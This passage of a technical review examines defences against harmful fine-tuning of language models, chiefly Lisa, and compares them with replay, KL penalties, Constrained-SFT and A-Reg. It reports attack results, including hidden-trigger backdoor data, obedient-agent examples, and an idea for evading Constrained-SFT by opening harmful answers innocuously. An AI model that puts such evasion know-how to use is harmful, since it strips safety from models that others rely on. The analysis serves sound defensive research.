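The scores for SFT and VLGuard level off at about 2,000 examples, while Lisa's is still rising at 5,000. Over that range, Lisa's lead over VLGuard shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.7. The comparison stops at 5,000, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain for a customer with 50,000 examples.

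### Harder tasks and other models

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that Lisa maintains accuracy on the user tasks. This is nearly right for sentiment labels but not generally true for the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each cell in this table gives the harmful score and then the task accuracy. The AG News task is to sort news articles by topic.

| Model and task | SFT | Vaccine | VLGuard | BSO | Lisa |
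|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, GSM8K | 53.8 / 6.6 | 51.4 / 6.7 | 49.2 / 7.1 | 48.0 / 7.4 | 35.0 / 2.4 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 52.3 / 22.1 | 49.6 / 19.1 | 48.9 / 21.5 | 48.0 / 23.0 | 36.8 / 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.9 / 24.3 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 46.1 / 22.8 | 43.4 / 23.4 | 36.7 / 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 51.2 / 93.9 | 46.3 / 81.8 | 43.9 / 95.2 | 45.9 / 95.5 | 39.8 / 96.0 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 52.4 / 91.9 | 48.6 / 85.7 | 43.9 / 90.0 | 47.8 / 91.2 | 40.5 / 89.6 |
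| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 38.5 / 45.6 | 33.0 / 10.7 | 37.5 / 43.3 | 37.4 / 41.8 | 33.1 / 41.4 |

OPT-2.7B and Llama2-7B each solve 42 fewer of the 1,000 test problems under Lisa than under SFT. For OPT, that is nearly two thirds of the problems it solves under SFT. BSO uses the same share of its steps for alignment data and loses no accuracy on either model, so Lisa's proximal penalty is probably the cause.

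Mistral's accuracy on mathematics rises instead with Lisa, from 24.3% to 28.0%. A Mistral model that skipped alignment reached 34.6%, so alignment training seems to have lowered accuracy by about ten points. Lisa seems to have recovered part of that loss, though it is unclear how. Chance may also have contributed, since with 1,000 problems the gain is just under two standard errors.

The GSM8K result also raises Lisa's four-task average for Mistral. Lisa's average accuracy is 63.7, almost level with SFT's 63.9, but without GSM8K the averages are 75.6 for Lisa and 77.2 for SFT. The AlpacaEval test has only 122 prompts, so Lisa's 4.3-point loss there is well within sampling error. Lisa reduces the average harmful score from 47.3 to 37.5, a drop of 9.7 points when calculated from unrounded scores, but the paper's text reports 11.17%.

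Vaccine's accuracy collapses on Mistral, to 8.9 on GSM8K and 10.7 on AlpacaEval. This did not happen on Llama2-7B, so Vaccine's settings may not have suited Mistral. Lisa's large accuracy lead over Vaccine on Mistral is therefore weak evidence for Lisa.

### Combining Lisa with other defences

A provider can also use Vaccine and Lisa together. Huang and colleagues tested this on SST-2.

| Method | Clean | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | Average | Average task accuracy |
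|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 46.9 | 94.5 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 94.8 |
| Vaccine and Lisa | 27.9 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 32.9 | 94.0 |

The authors write that the combination reduces the average harmful score by 23% compared with Vaccine alone. In the table, the reduction is 14 points, or 30% in relative terms, and neither figure matches the reported 23%. They also write that the combination has the lowest score in every group, but on clean data Vaccine alone scores 1.3 points lower.

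Combining Vaccine with Lisa is still useful. The harmful score is 6 to 8 points lower than with Lisa alone at every ratio, including on clean data, which suggests that Vaccine mainly provides a safer starting model. Lisa preserves most of that advantage, whereas a little harmful data eliminates it under plain SFT.

The second combination filters the fine-tuning data before applying Lisa. The BeaverTails moderation model removes the examples it classifies as harmful, and the provider fine-tunes on the rest. The table cells show harmful scores.

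| Harmful ratio | SFT | Lisa | Filter and SFT | Filter and Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.2 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 0.2 | 46.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.5 | 46.2 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 33.7 |
| 0.8 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 35.5 |
| 1 | 45.5 | 41.3 | 37.2 | 33.8 |
| Average | 45.9 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 34.2 |

Plain SFT with the filter does about as well as Lisa without it. Combining Lisa with the filter lowers the score to roughly that of the aligned model. At p = 0.1 the accuracy is 94.9, compared with 94.7 for SFT with no filter. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* reports a false-positive rate of 3.64% for the filter, so at p = 0.1 it removes about 164 of the 4,500 harmless examples, which evidently does little harm to SST-2 accuracy.

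This is the best result in the paper for a provider, but the test favours the filter. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, the dataset the filter was made for, and the same moderation model then computes the harmful score. Any kind of harm the model fails to recognise can therefore enter the training data and go uncounted in the test. A customer who disguised the harmful examples, as in the obedient-agent attack of Qi and colleagues, would probably get many more of them past the filter.

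### How much is noise

Several of the paper's tables repeat the same settings, which gives a rough idea of how stable the numbers are. BSO at p = 0.1 scores 49.0 in one table and 48.4 in another, and Lisa scores 40.2 and 40.9. Differences this small would not affect any of the conclusions above.

SFT at p = 0.1 scores 46.2 in the filter experiment and 51.6 in the main comparison. SFT scores are 5.4 to 7.1 points lower in the filter experiment at every ratio the two share, and Lisa's are about 3 points lower. Noise would not push every result in the same direction, so some condition probably changed between the two sets of runs. Lisa's lead over SFT at p = 0.1 also differs, at 11.4 points in the filter experiment and 8.9 in the main comparison. Scores from different tables are therefore not safe to compare, even within this paper.

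Lisa's accuracy on GSM8K is unstable. With the default setting, Llama2-7B scores 17.9% in the model comparison, 4.2 points below SFT. In a table on step allocation that appears to use the same model, it scores 14.3%, 7.8 points below SFT.

None of the results has an error bar. On the NeurIPS checklist, Huang and colleagues answered "Yes" to the question about statistical significance, citing their hyperparameter analysis and repeated experiments in different settings. But varying the settings doesn't show how much a result changes when the same training run is repeated with another random seed. Only the sampling error can be estimated. With 1,000 test requests and a harmful score between 40 and 50, the standard error is about 1.6 points, or 2.2 for the difference between two methods if their scores are treated as independent. A single 3.7-point lead for Lisa over VLGuard could therefore be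 due to chance. But Lisa beats VLGuard in all 14 distinct settings with harmful data across the comparisons of ratio, dataset size, model and task, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What the design leaves out

The ranking is thus fairly reliable under the conditions tested, but those conditions are narrow. OPT dates from 2022, and Llama2 and Mistral from 2023. The group aligned all three models itself, using only SFT. The tasks are mostly short classification problems and school mathematics. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limited range and suggest conversation and agent tasks for future work. They also did not test for over-refusal.

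The most serious limitation is probably that BeaverTails supplies the alignment data, the harmful user examples, the test requests and the moderation model. Each alignment phase of Lisa therefore trains the model to give safe answers to the same kinds of request as those in the attack and the test. A real provider must choose its alignment data without knowing what a customer will upload, and the protection may be weaker where the two don't match.

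The high floor matters as well, because a defence can look close to perfect by returning the model to a mediocre level of safety.

### The group's later reruns of Lisa

Two later papers from the same group test Lisa as a baseline under other conditions. *Booster* (2024) uses an enriched version of the BeaverTails data for alignment, a larger adapter (rank 32) and 1,000 user examples. The alignment is far better. After SFT on clean SST-2 data, Llama2-7B has a harmful score of 1.3, compared with 34.6 in the Lisa experiments. When 10% of the user data is harmful (p = 0.1), SFT raises the score to 33.7 and Lisa raises it to 23.7, which means that the model trained with Lisa still gives harmful answers to nearly a quarter of harmful requests. With p = 0.2, the scores are 61.7 and 39.1. At each ratio, Lisa prevents only about a third of the increase in the score that SFT causes.

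The same paper also tests Lisa on newer models. On SST-2 with p = 0.1, Lisa lowers the harmful score from 64.3 to 30.8 for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 9.5 for Qwen2-7B, while accuracy falls by less than a point. For Llama2-7B on GSM8K, *Booster* reports that the harmful score falls from 14.8 to 5.1 and accuracy from 15.2 to 12.0, much the same pattern as in the original experiments.

*Antidote* (2024) reports worse results for Lisa, using a rank of 256 and a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the original value. With 5,000 SST-2 examples and p = 0.2, Lisa scores 68.2 and SFT 79.4. Lisa barely learns the task with fewer examples, reaching 49.5% accuracy with 2,000 and 33.7% with 1,000, while SFT stays above 94%. In the original experiments, Lisa reached 91.3% with 1,000 examples, so how much data it needs depends heavily on the training settings.

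In the GSM8K runs in *Antidote*, Lisa's harmful score rises as its accuracy improves. After five epochs, Lisa has a harmful score of 54.8 but solves only 4.5% of the problems. After ten, it solves 21.7% and its harmful score is 71.5. At 20 epochs, Lisa and SFT both solve 21.9%, and Lisa's safety advantage is down to 4.6 points, with harmful scores of 73.2 for Lisa and 77.8 for SFT.

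## Experiments that separate safety replay from limits on drift

Lisa trains on safety examples and also limits how much each phase can change the model's weights. Comparing it with BSO shows what the limit adds to training on safety examples, but gives little evidence about the effect of either alone. Several later studies test the two separately, though mostly in other forms. They mix safety examples into the user data instead of alternating between them, and often limit changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights.

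### Replay and output matching on the same examples

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separates safety replay from limits on drift most clearly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they mixed the same 500 safety examples into each. In 350 of the safety examples, a harmful request was paired with a refusal. In the other 150, a harmless but suspicious-looking request was paired with a helpful answer.

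The loss had three parts:

L = task loss + β · replay loss + α · matching loss.

The replay loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the 500 stored answers, so it trains the model to give those answers. The matching loss trains the model to keep its original logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. It is the squared difference between the logits of the model being trained and those of the original model on the same 500 examples. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four methods.

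The table shows attack success on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and over-refusal on 500 difficult harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Both are percentages, averaged over three orderings of the tasks.

| Method | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Neither | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
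| Replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, replay cut attack success to 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Output matching cut attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. It prevented the damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have done, but it also preserved the original model's compliance with about half of the harmful requests.

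The difference is more striking because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado limited the 500 examples to harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. Replay therefore trained Mistral to refuse requests it already refused, and the model generalised this to many other requests, both harmful and harmless.

Llama started out safe and very cautious. Output matching left over-refusal only 2.5 points higher than in the original model, but 63.8 points higher than after plain fine-tuning, which had made Llama much more willing to answer difficult harmless prompts. The second comparison is probably also relevant to a provider deciding whether to use a defence at all. On XSTest, an easier set of 250 harmless prompts, the original Llama refused 4.8%, compared with 24.9% after replay, 4.5% after matching and 10.5% after both.

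Adding matching to replay thus reduces over-refusal, although it raises attack success on Mistral by six points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also point out that the two effects are not additive. Replay lowers Mistral's attack success by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 when matching is already on, a shortfall of 29 points. Most of this shortfall arises because attack success with matching on is only 46.7%, so replay could lower it by at most 46.7 points. That limit accounts for 21.9 points of the shortfall on Mistral, and the equivalent limit accounts for 32.2 of 33.6 on Llama. The results are therefore weak evidence that the two signals interfere with each other.

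Task scores barely reflect the over-refusal. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with all four methods. The Lisa experiments did not test for over-refusal, so they could not have detected it.

The contrast between replay and matching also appeared across three random seeds and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, where replay raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6% and matching raised it to 82.4%. But the study never varied the number of safety examples. None of its user data was harmful, so it measured how well the methods prevent forgetting but did not test them against an attack.

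### The same ingredients with harmful user data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, did include harmful data and also tested Lisa. They aligned Llama2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on GSM8K, SST-2 or Python programming. Methods that needed safety data during fine-tuning got an amount equal to 5% of the user data, or 250 examples for GSM8K.

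The table gives results at a harmful ratio of 0.1. Each cell shows attack success, then task accuracy, then over-refusal where they measured it.

| Method | GSM8K | Python |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.7 / 22.4 / 1.3 | 86.9 / 20.1 / 0.9 |
| Mixing (SafeInstr) | 5.8 / 21.4 / – | 7.2 / 19.5 / – |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 / 18.0 | 1.2 / 17.1 / 23.5 |
| Output matching on safety data | 2.3 / 20.8 / 14.4 | 1.7 / 19.5 / 16.1 |
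| Hidden-state matching on user data | 2.7 / 20.4 / 3.0 | 4.3 / 18.3 / 2.1 |

Mixing and Lisa both train on safety examples, so the gap between them roughly shows the combined effect of alternation and the penalty. Lisa's attack success is 4 points lower on GSM8K and 6 points lower on Python, but its accuracy is also lower, by 1.4 and 2.4 points. On SST-2, attack success is about the same, at 6.4% for mixing and 6.6% for Lisa.

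Models fine-tuned with Lisa over-refused often, rejecting 18% of harmless prompts after GSM8K, 8.5% after SST-2 and 23.5% after Python, compared with about 1% for SFT. Some of this may come from the original alignment, but Alssum and colleagues do not give the aligned model's rate before fine-tuning. The same uncertainty applies to output matching, which preserves its reference model's tendency to refuse, because that model had just been trained on 5,000 refusals.

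The method in the last row of the table uses no safety data during fine-tuning. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its logits, on the customer's own prompts. It has low attack success and hardly any over-refusal in the table, but at a harmful ratio of 0.2 on GSM8K its attack success jumps to 55.6%, compared with 3.9% for Lisa and 3.5% for output matching. The figures at 0.1 are also suspicious, because all three attack success rates and two of the three accuracies are identical, to the decimal, to those for clean user data. One table may repeat the other's numbers.

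The collapse at 0.2 fits how the method works. On a harmful prompt in the user data, the task loss favours a harmful answer and the penalty counteracts it. As harmful examples become more common, the task loss can outweigh the penalty, and there are no safety examples to correct the model. Output matching on safety data was more robust, with an attack success rate of 4.8% at a ratio of 0.3, compared with 7.1% for Lisa.

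Alssum and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on two other models. Lisa was too weak on Mistral-7B, where it left attack success at 19.5%, compared with 7.1% for output matching at almost the same accuracy. On Gemma-2B, attack success with Lisa was only 0.6%, but the constraint was too strict and the model solved just 21.0% of the problems, compared with 30.4% for SFT and 32.6% for output matching.

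Lisa may still work for a provider with little alignment data. Huang and colleagues had used 10,000 safety examples. In this experiment, cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate against Lisa on GSM8K only from 1.8% to 3.1%.

### Why distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour

Lisa's penalty charges the same amount for moving any weight by a given distance, but weights differ greatly in how much they affect the answers. For a small change δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately

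½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries are the importance values Fᵢ in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). A plain squared distance, ‖δ‖², in effect replaces F with the identity matrix, as if all directions mattered equally.

Suppose that a model with two weights, u and v, starts its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal or an agreement, and that the refusal's logit exceeds the other by 2 + 100u + v. Both weights are zero after alignment, so the model refuses 88% of the time. Reducing the logit difference by 4 cuts the refusal rate to 12%. This can be done by lowering u by 0.04, a squared distance of 0.0016, or by lowering v by 4, a squared distance of 16. A penalty on squared distance that is strong enough to hold u in place would also hold v almost completely still, even when the customer's task needs v to change.

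EWC is meant to solve this by weighting each distance by Fᵢ. Alssum and colleagues, unlike Huang and colleagues, included these weights, but the resulting penalty did not suit both GSM8K and Python. On harmless GSM8K data, the method lowered attack success only from 66.0% to 44.8%. On Python, attack success fell from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the programming score also fell, from 20.7 to 8.5.

One possible reason is that Fᵢ can understate a weight's importance when the model is very sure of its refusals. In the example, the Fisher value for the difference in logits is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of refusing. It is about 0.1 when the difference is 2, but only 0.00005 when the difference is 10. EWC would then let the weights behind the refusal move freely, even though a large enough movement would still undo the refusal.

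Measures of internal change have a similar problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the new direction and the original was 0.74 after fine-tuning Mistral with no defence and 0.72 with replay. The direction had turned by nearly the same amount in both models, but the undefended model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the replay model with 1.0%.

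### Constrained-SFT

A provider can instead limit changes in the output probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, do this with Constrained-SFT, which is strictest near the start of the answer. They found that a chat model's safety depends heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. The unaligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned chat version gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when they forced its replies to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning attacks also change the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. In one run on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%.

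Write p(yₜ) for the probability that the current model gives to the t-th token of the customer's answer, and p₀(yₜ) for the probability under the aligned model, each given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss on one answer is

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and βₜ sets how strict the limit is at position t. The gradient shows what this does. For each token, it equals the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

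2/(1 + r^βₜ), with r = p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ).

At the start of training, r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the method behaves exactly like SFT. As training makes a token more likely than it was under the aligned model, the factor shrinks and the token influences training less.

Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as likely as before, the factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The limit is tightest on tokens two to five, and later tokens train almost normally.

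This hinders harmful examples more than most others, although the method never identifies which examples are harmful. If the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, so even at β = 2 the factor stays at 0.4 or above. A token that opens a harmful answer might start with a probability of 0.001, which has to rise several hundredfold before the token becomes likely. After a hundredfold rise, the factor at β = 2 is down to 0.0002.

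The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first three rows are attacks from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and the others are harmless tasks.

| User data | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, Constrained-SFT | Task score, SFT | Task score, Constrained-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Obedient-agent examples | 79.5 | 8.1 | – | – |
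| Hidden trigger, tested with it | 90.9 | 10.9 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Constrained-SFT uses no safety examples, so a limit on drift can protect a model without replay, even against entirely harmful data. Accuracy drops only slightly except on GSM8K, where Llama loses 4.3 points, though Gemma-1.1-7B scores 63.6 there against 63.3 for SFT.

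The factor never reaches zero, so the method slows harmful learning but does not prevent it, and longer training could in principle overcome it. An attacker who knew about the limit might also write harmful answers that begin innocuously, since the later tokens are almost unprotected.

### Tasks that need new behaviour

A limit on how much a model's outputs can change could also block the changes the customer is paying for. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They were studying a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

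They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. One defence adds λ times the KL divergence between the new and original models' outputs, measured on the user data, to the training loss. Another interleaves extra instruction-following examples, amounting to 5% of the user data. Unlike Lisa's alignment data, these examples are answers to harmless requests.

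Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage for questions from the training domain. The KL divergence penalty has λ = 0.1.

| Training data | No defence | KL divergence penalty | Random interleaving | Selected interleaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.6 / 51.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
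| Medical | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Both approaches largely stop the bad behaviour from spreading to general questions. Interleaving leaves the trained behaviour itself intact, which Kaczér and colleagues consider an advantage because they want customers to be able to train unusual narrow behaviour. But it would fail as a defence against harmful fine-tuning, since the model still gives misaligned answers to about half of the medical questions. This suggests that replaying general good behaviour does not correct the specific harm in the user data.

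The KL divergence penalty also reduces the trained behaviour, because it acts on the customer's own examples. For the same reason, it can prevent legitimate learning. Kaczér and colleagues made up an arithmetic task in which plus means times and times means plus. SFT scored 30.0% and random interleaving 28.5%, but the model trained with the penalty scored 0%. The original model gives the required answers very low probability, and the penalty strongly discourages raising it.

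A more realistic task gave the opposite result. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the penalised model scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for SFT. The penalty may therefore reduce performance on tasks that contradict what the model already does, but not on tasks that add knowledge.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on its strength. On the legal data, λ = 0.03 left 18.4% of general answers misaligned. At λ = 0.3, almost none were misaligned, but the model had also learned almost nothing of the training behaviour. A strong penalty also impeded learning when the smaller Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 61.3% at 1.0, below the untrained model's 66.3%. With 5% of other data interleaved, accuracy was 91.3%.

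Random interleaving has a different drawback. Raising the share of interleaved data from 5% to 50% on the legal data cut general misalignment from 2.3% to 0.6%, but raised the rate of incoherent answers from 20.0% to 27.7%. With the KL divergence penalty at λ = 0.1, only about 2% of answers were incoherent. A separate penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect at any strength tested. It did not hinder the swapped arithmetic either, so it was probably too weak. All these results come from single runs, except the reinforcement-learning figures, which average three seeds.

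### How to weight and choose the safety examples

Replay requires choosing how much weight to give the safety examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that the best fixed weight depends on the task.

The protection also weakened with longer training. With safety examples mixed into 100 harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 25.4% after five epochs and 64.7% after 20. Even when the user data was harmless mathematics, the rate rose from 4.5% to 13.5% over the same period.

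Their explanation is that a fixed weight ignores the direction of the gradients. The safety and task gradients often point in partly opposite directions, and adding them together still leaves some movement against safety. An older method, A-GEM, uses the safety examples to correct each step instead. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of the safety loss. If g · s is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

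g − (g · s/‖s‖²) s,

which removes the part of the step that would raise the safety loss. For small enough steps, training can no longer increase the loss on the stored examples. In the tests by Alssum and colleagues, this kept attack success below 2% on clean data, but with 10% harmful data the rate was 16.6% on GSM8K and 15.0% on SST-2. Blocking steps that conflict with a small set of safety examples does not necessarily block steps that make the model comply with other harmful requests.

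Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger version, safety-preserving fine-tuning. It computes a safety gradient from a single example and, whenever the task gradient conflicts with it, removes about ten directions from the task gradient of each weight matrix. After five epochs on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama was 1.9%, compared with 95.5% for SFT. In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% for SFT. Their theorem on the rate of safety drift assumes that the removed directions contain the whole safety gradient, but in their measurements on Llama, the top ten directions contained 85% of its squared norm.

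The choice of safety examples matters too, mainly when there are few of them. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They first sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. Refusals of harmful requests helped most. The team then compared drawing these refusals evenly from each category of harm with selecting them at random. The table shows attack success on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, with the reported margins.

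| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals, balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 ± 2.5 | 46.9 ± 1.6 |
| 150 | 27.4 ± 3.7 | 20.4 ± 3.0 |
| 250 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 11.9 ± 1.5 |
| 500 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 7.8 ± 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 0.7 |

Careful selection improves the result by seven points at 150 examples and by less than one at 1,000. Adding more random examples has a much larger effect than selecting examples carefully, but Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal on XSTest also rises with the number of examples. In their abstract, they report a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% additional data. The matching entry in their results uses 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, so the abstract seems to have a misplaced decimal point.

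Kaczér and colleagues reached a different conclusion about refusals. Their selected interleaving picks examples on which deliberately misaligned models have a much higher loss than the aligned model. Many of the top examples were refusals, and they filtered these out because refusals led to more incoherent answers to ordinary questions. The two findings are compatible, because Pham and colleagues measured replies to harmful requests and Kaczér and colleagues measured replies to general ones. Refusals seem to be the most efficient examples for teaching a model to refuse, but they have side effects on replies to other requests.

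To reduce over-refusal, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept both training signals on and changed the 500 safety examples from 70% harmful requests to an even split between harmful and harmless ones. In two task orders on Mistral, this lowered over-refusal by 11 and 15 points and raised attack success by 5.5 and 1.2 points. A provider using Lisa could make the same change to its alignment data without altering the algorithm.

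Selection can also apply to the customer's data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that examples with large gradients weaken safety most, while a model can learn the task from examples with moderate gradients with little loss of alignment. Dropping the large-gradient examples would limit drift without a penalty term. It would probably work badly for a task like the swapped arithmetic, where nearly every example contradicts the original model and so has a large gradient.

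## Independent tests against other defences

In 2026, three other research groups used Lisa as a baseline for their own defences. Goel and colleagues compared it with adaptive regularisation (A-Reg), which strengthens a KL divergence penalty when the training data looks risky. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method that changes both alignment and fine-tuning. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a repair that the provider applies after fine-tuning. Lisa was safer than SFT in every run, but the model still answered about 1% to 69% of harmful requests, depending on the run.

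| | A-Reg test | Antibody test | SLDR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Five instruction-tuned models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | Three models the group aligned itself, 7 to 9 billion | Four instruction-tuned models, 7 to 8 billion |
| User examples | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful ratio | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Training steps | about 750 | about 1,250 | 2,000 |
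| Harmful answers, SFT | 96–97% | 15–41% | 3–49% |
| Harmful answers, Lisa | 63–69% | 4–35% | 1–13% |

The number of steps follows from the dataset size, batch size and epochs. The AlpacaEval runs had 700 examples and more steps. The groups used different test requests and judges, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

### Training on harmful data alone

In the A-Reg test, every training example was harmful, so there was no legitimate task to learn. The table shows attack success in per cent.

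| Model | Before | SFT | Lisa | Constrained-SFT | A-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 65.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 69.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 67.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 63.2 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 12.7 | 9.1 |

In the paper's main comparison, Constrained-SFT scores between 4% and 14%, but those runs updated all the weights, while A-Reg trained only an adapter. When both methods use LoRA, as in the table, they tie on both Llama models.

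Lisa prevents 29% to 36% of the increase that SFT causes. This is close to its developers' own results, in which it prevented a little under half of the damage on entirely harmful data and about a third in the *Booster* reruns at much lower harmful ratios. The new finding is that other methods can do much better against the same attack.

The test may still have been unfair to Lisa. Goel and colleagues do not report the step allocation, proximal strength or alignment data they used, and the allocation matters a lot in such a short run. A default cycle takes 1,000 steps, but 300 examples in batches of eight over 20 epochs come to about 750. At the default, Lisa would take 100 alignment steps, then use the other 650 on the harmful examples, training on each one about 17 times. It would never return to the alignment data, so the run would amount to SFT with a fixed anchor instead of alternating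 optimisation. The learning rate was also ten times that of the original Lisa experiments, and Lisa had already done badly at that rate in *Antidote*.

The attack and the test used the same HEx-PHI requests, so A-Reg and Constrained-SFT could limit how far the model's outputs moved on exactly the requests being tested. Lisa's alignment data probably contained different requests. The overlap can't fully explain A-Reg's success, because its average harmful score across HEx-PHI and four other test sets was 6.5%, compared with 8.9% for Constrained-SFT and 62.9% for SFT. That comparison did not include Lisa.

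### How adaptive regularisation works

A-Reg minimises

(1 − β) · task loss + β · KL divergence,

where the KL divergence is between the current and starting models' outputs on the user data. The weight depends on a risk score s between 0 and 1:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

The penalty is weighted β/(1 − β) times as heavily as the task loss. This ratio is 1/9 for data that looks safe and 9 for data that looks fully harmful.

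The risk score can come from a probe or a judge. The probe is a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. The judge is the open model gpt-oss-20b, which rates generated answers from 1 to 5. After the attack on harmful data, the probe and judge versions of A-Reg differed by at most about 0.3 points.

This agreement is less informative than it seems, because if all the data is harmful, a working risk score stays high throughout, β stays near 0.9, and the adaptive penalty becomes a fixed one. When Goel and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 0.9, attack success was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, practically the same as with A-Reg. So the main result shows that a strong limit on output changes works, but not that adapting the limit helps.

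The same runs show how much a penalty's strength matters. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 took the same method from nearly useless, with attack success above 89%, to very good. The group used these runs, on the same attack, to choose the range of β for A-Reg. They report no similar search over ρ for Lisa, and a single untuned setting is weak evidence of what Lisa could achieve.

### The theory behind it

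Goel and colleagues support A-Reg with several theorems. Suppose that each example has a true risk r, and let q(β, r) measure how well a weight β balances task learning and safety at that risk. Their first theorem states that choosing the best weight β*(r) for each level of risk is on average at least as good as any single weight b:

E[q(β*(r), r)] ≥ E[q(b, r)].

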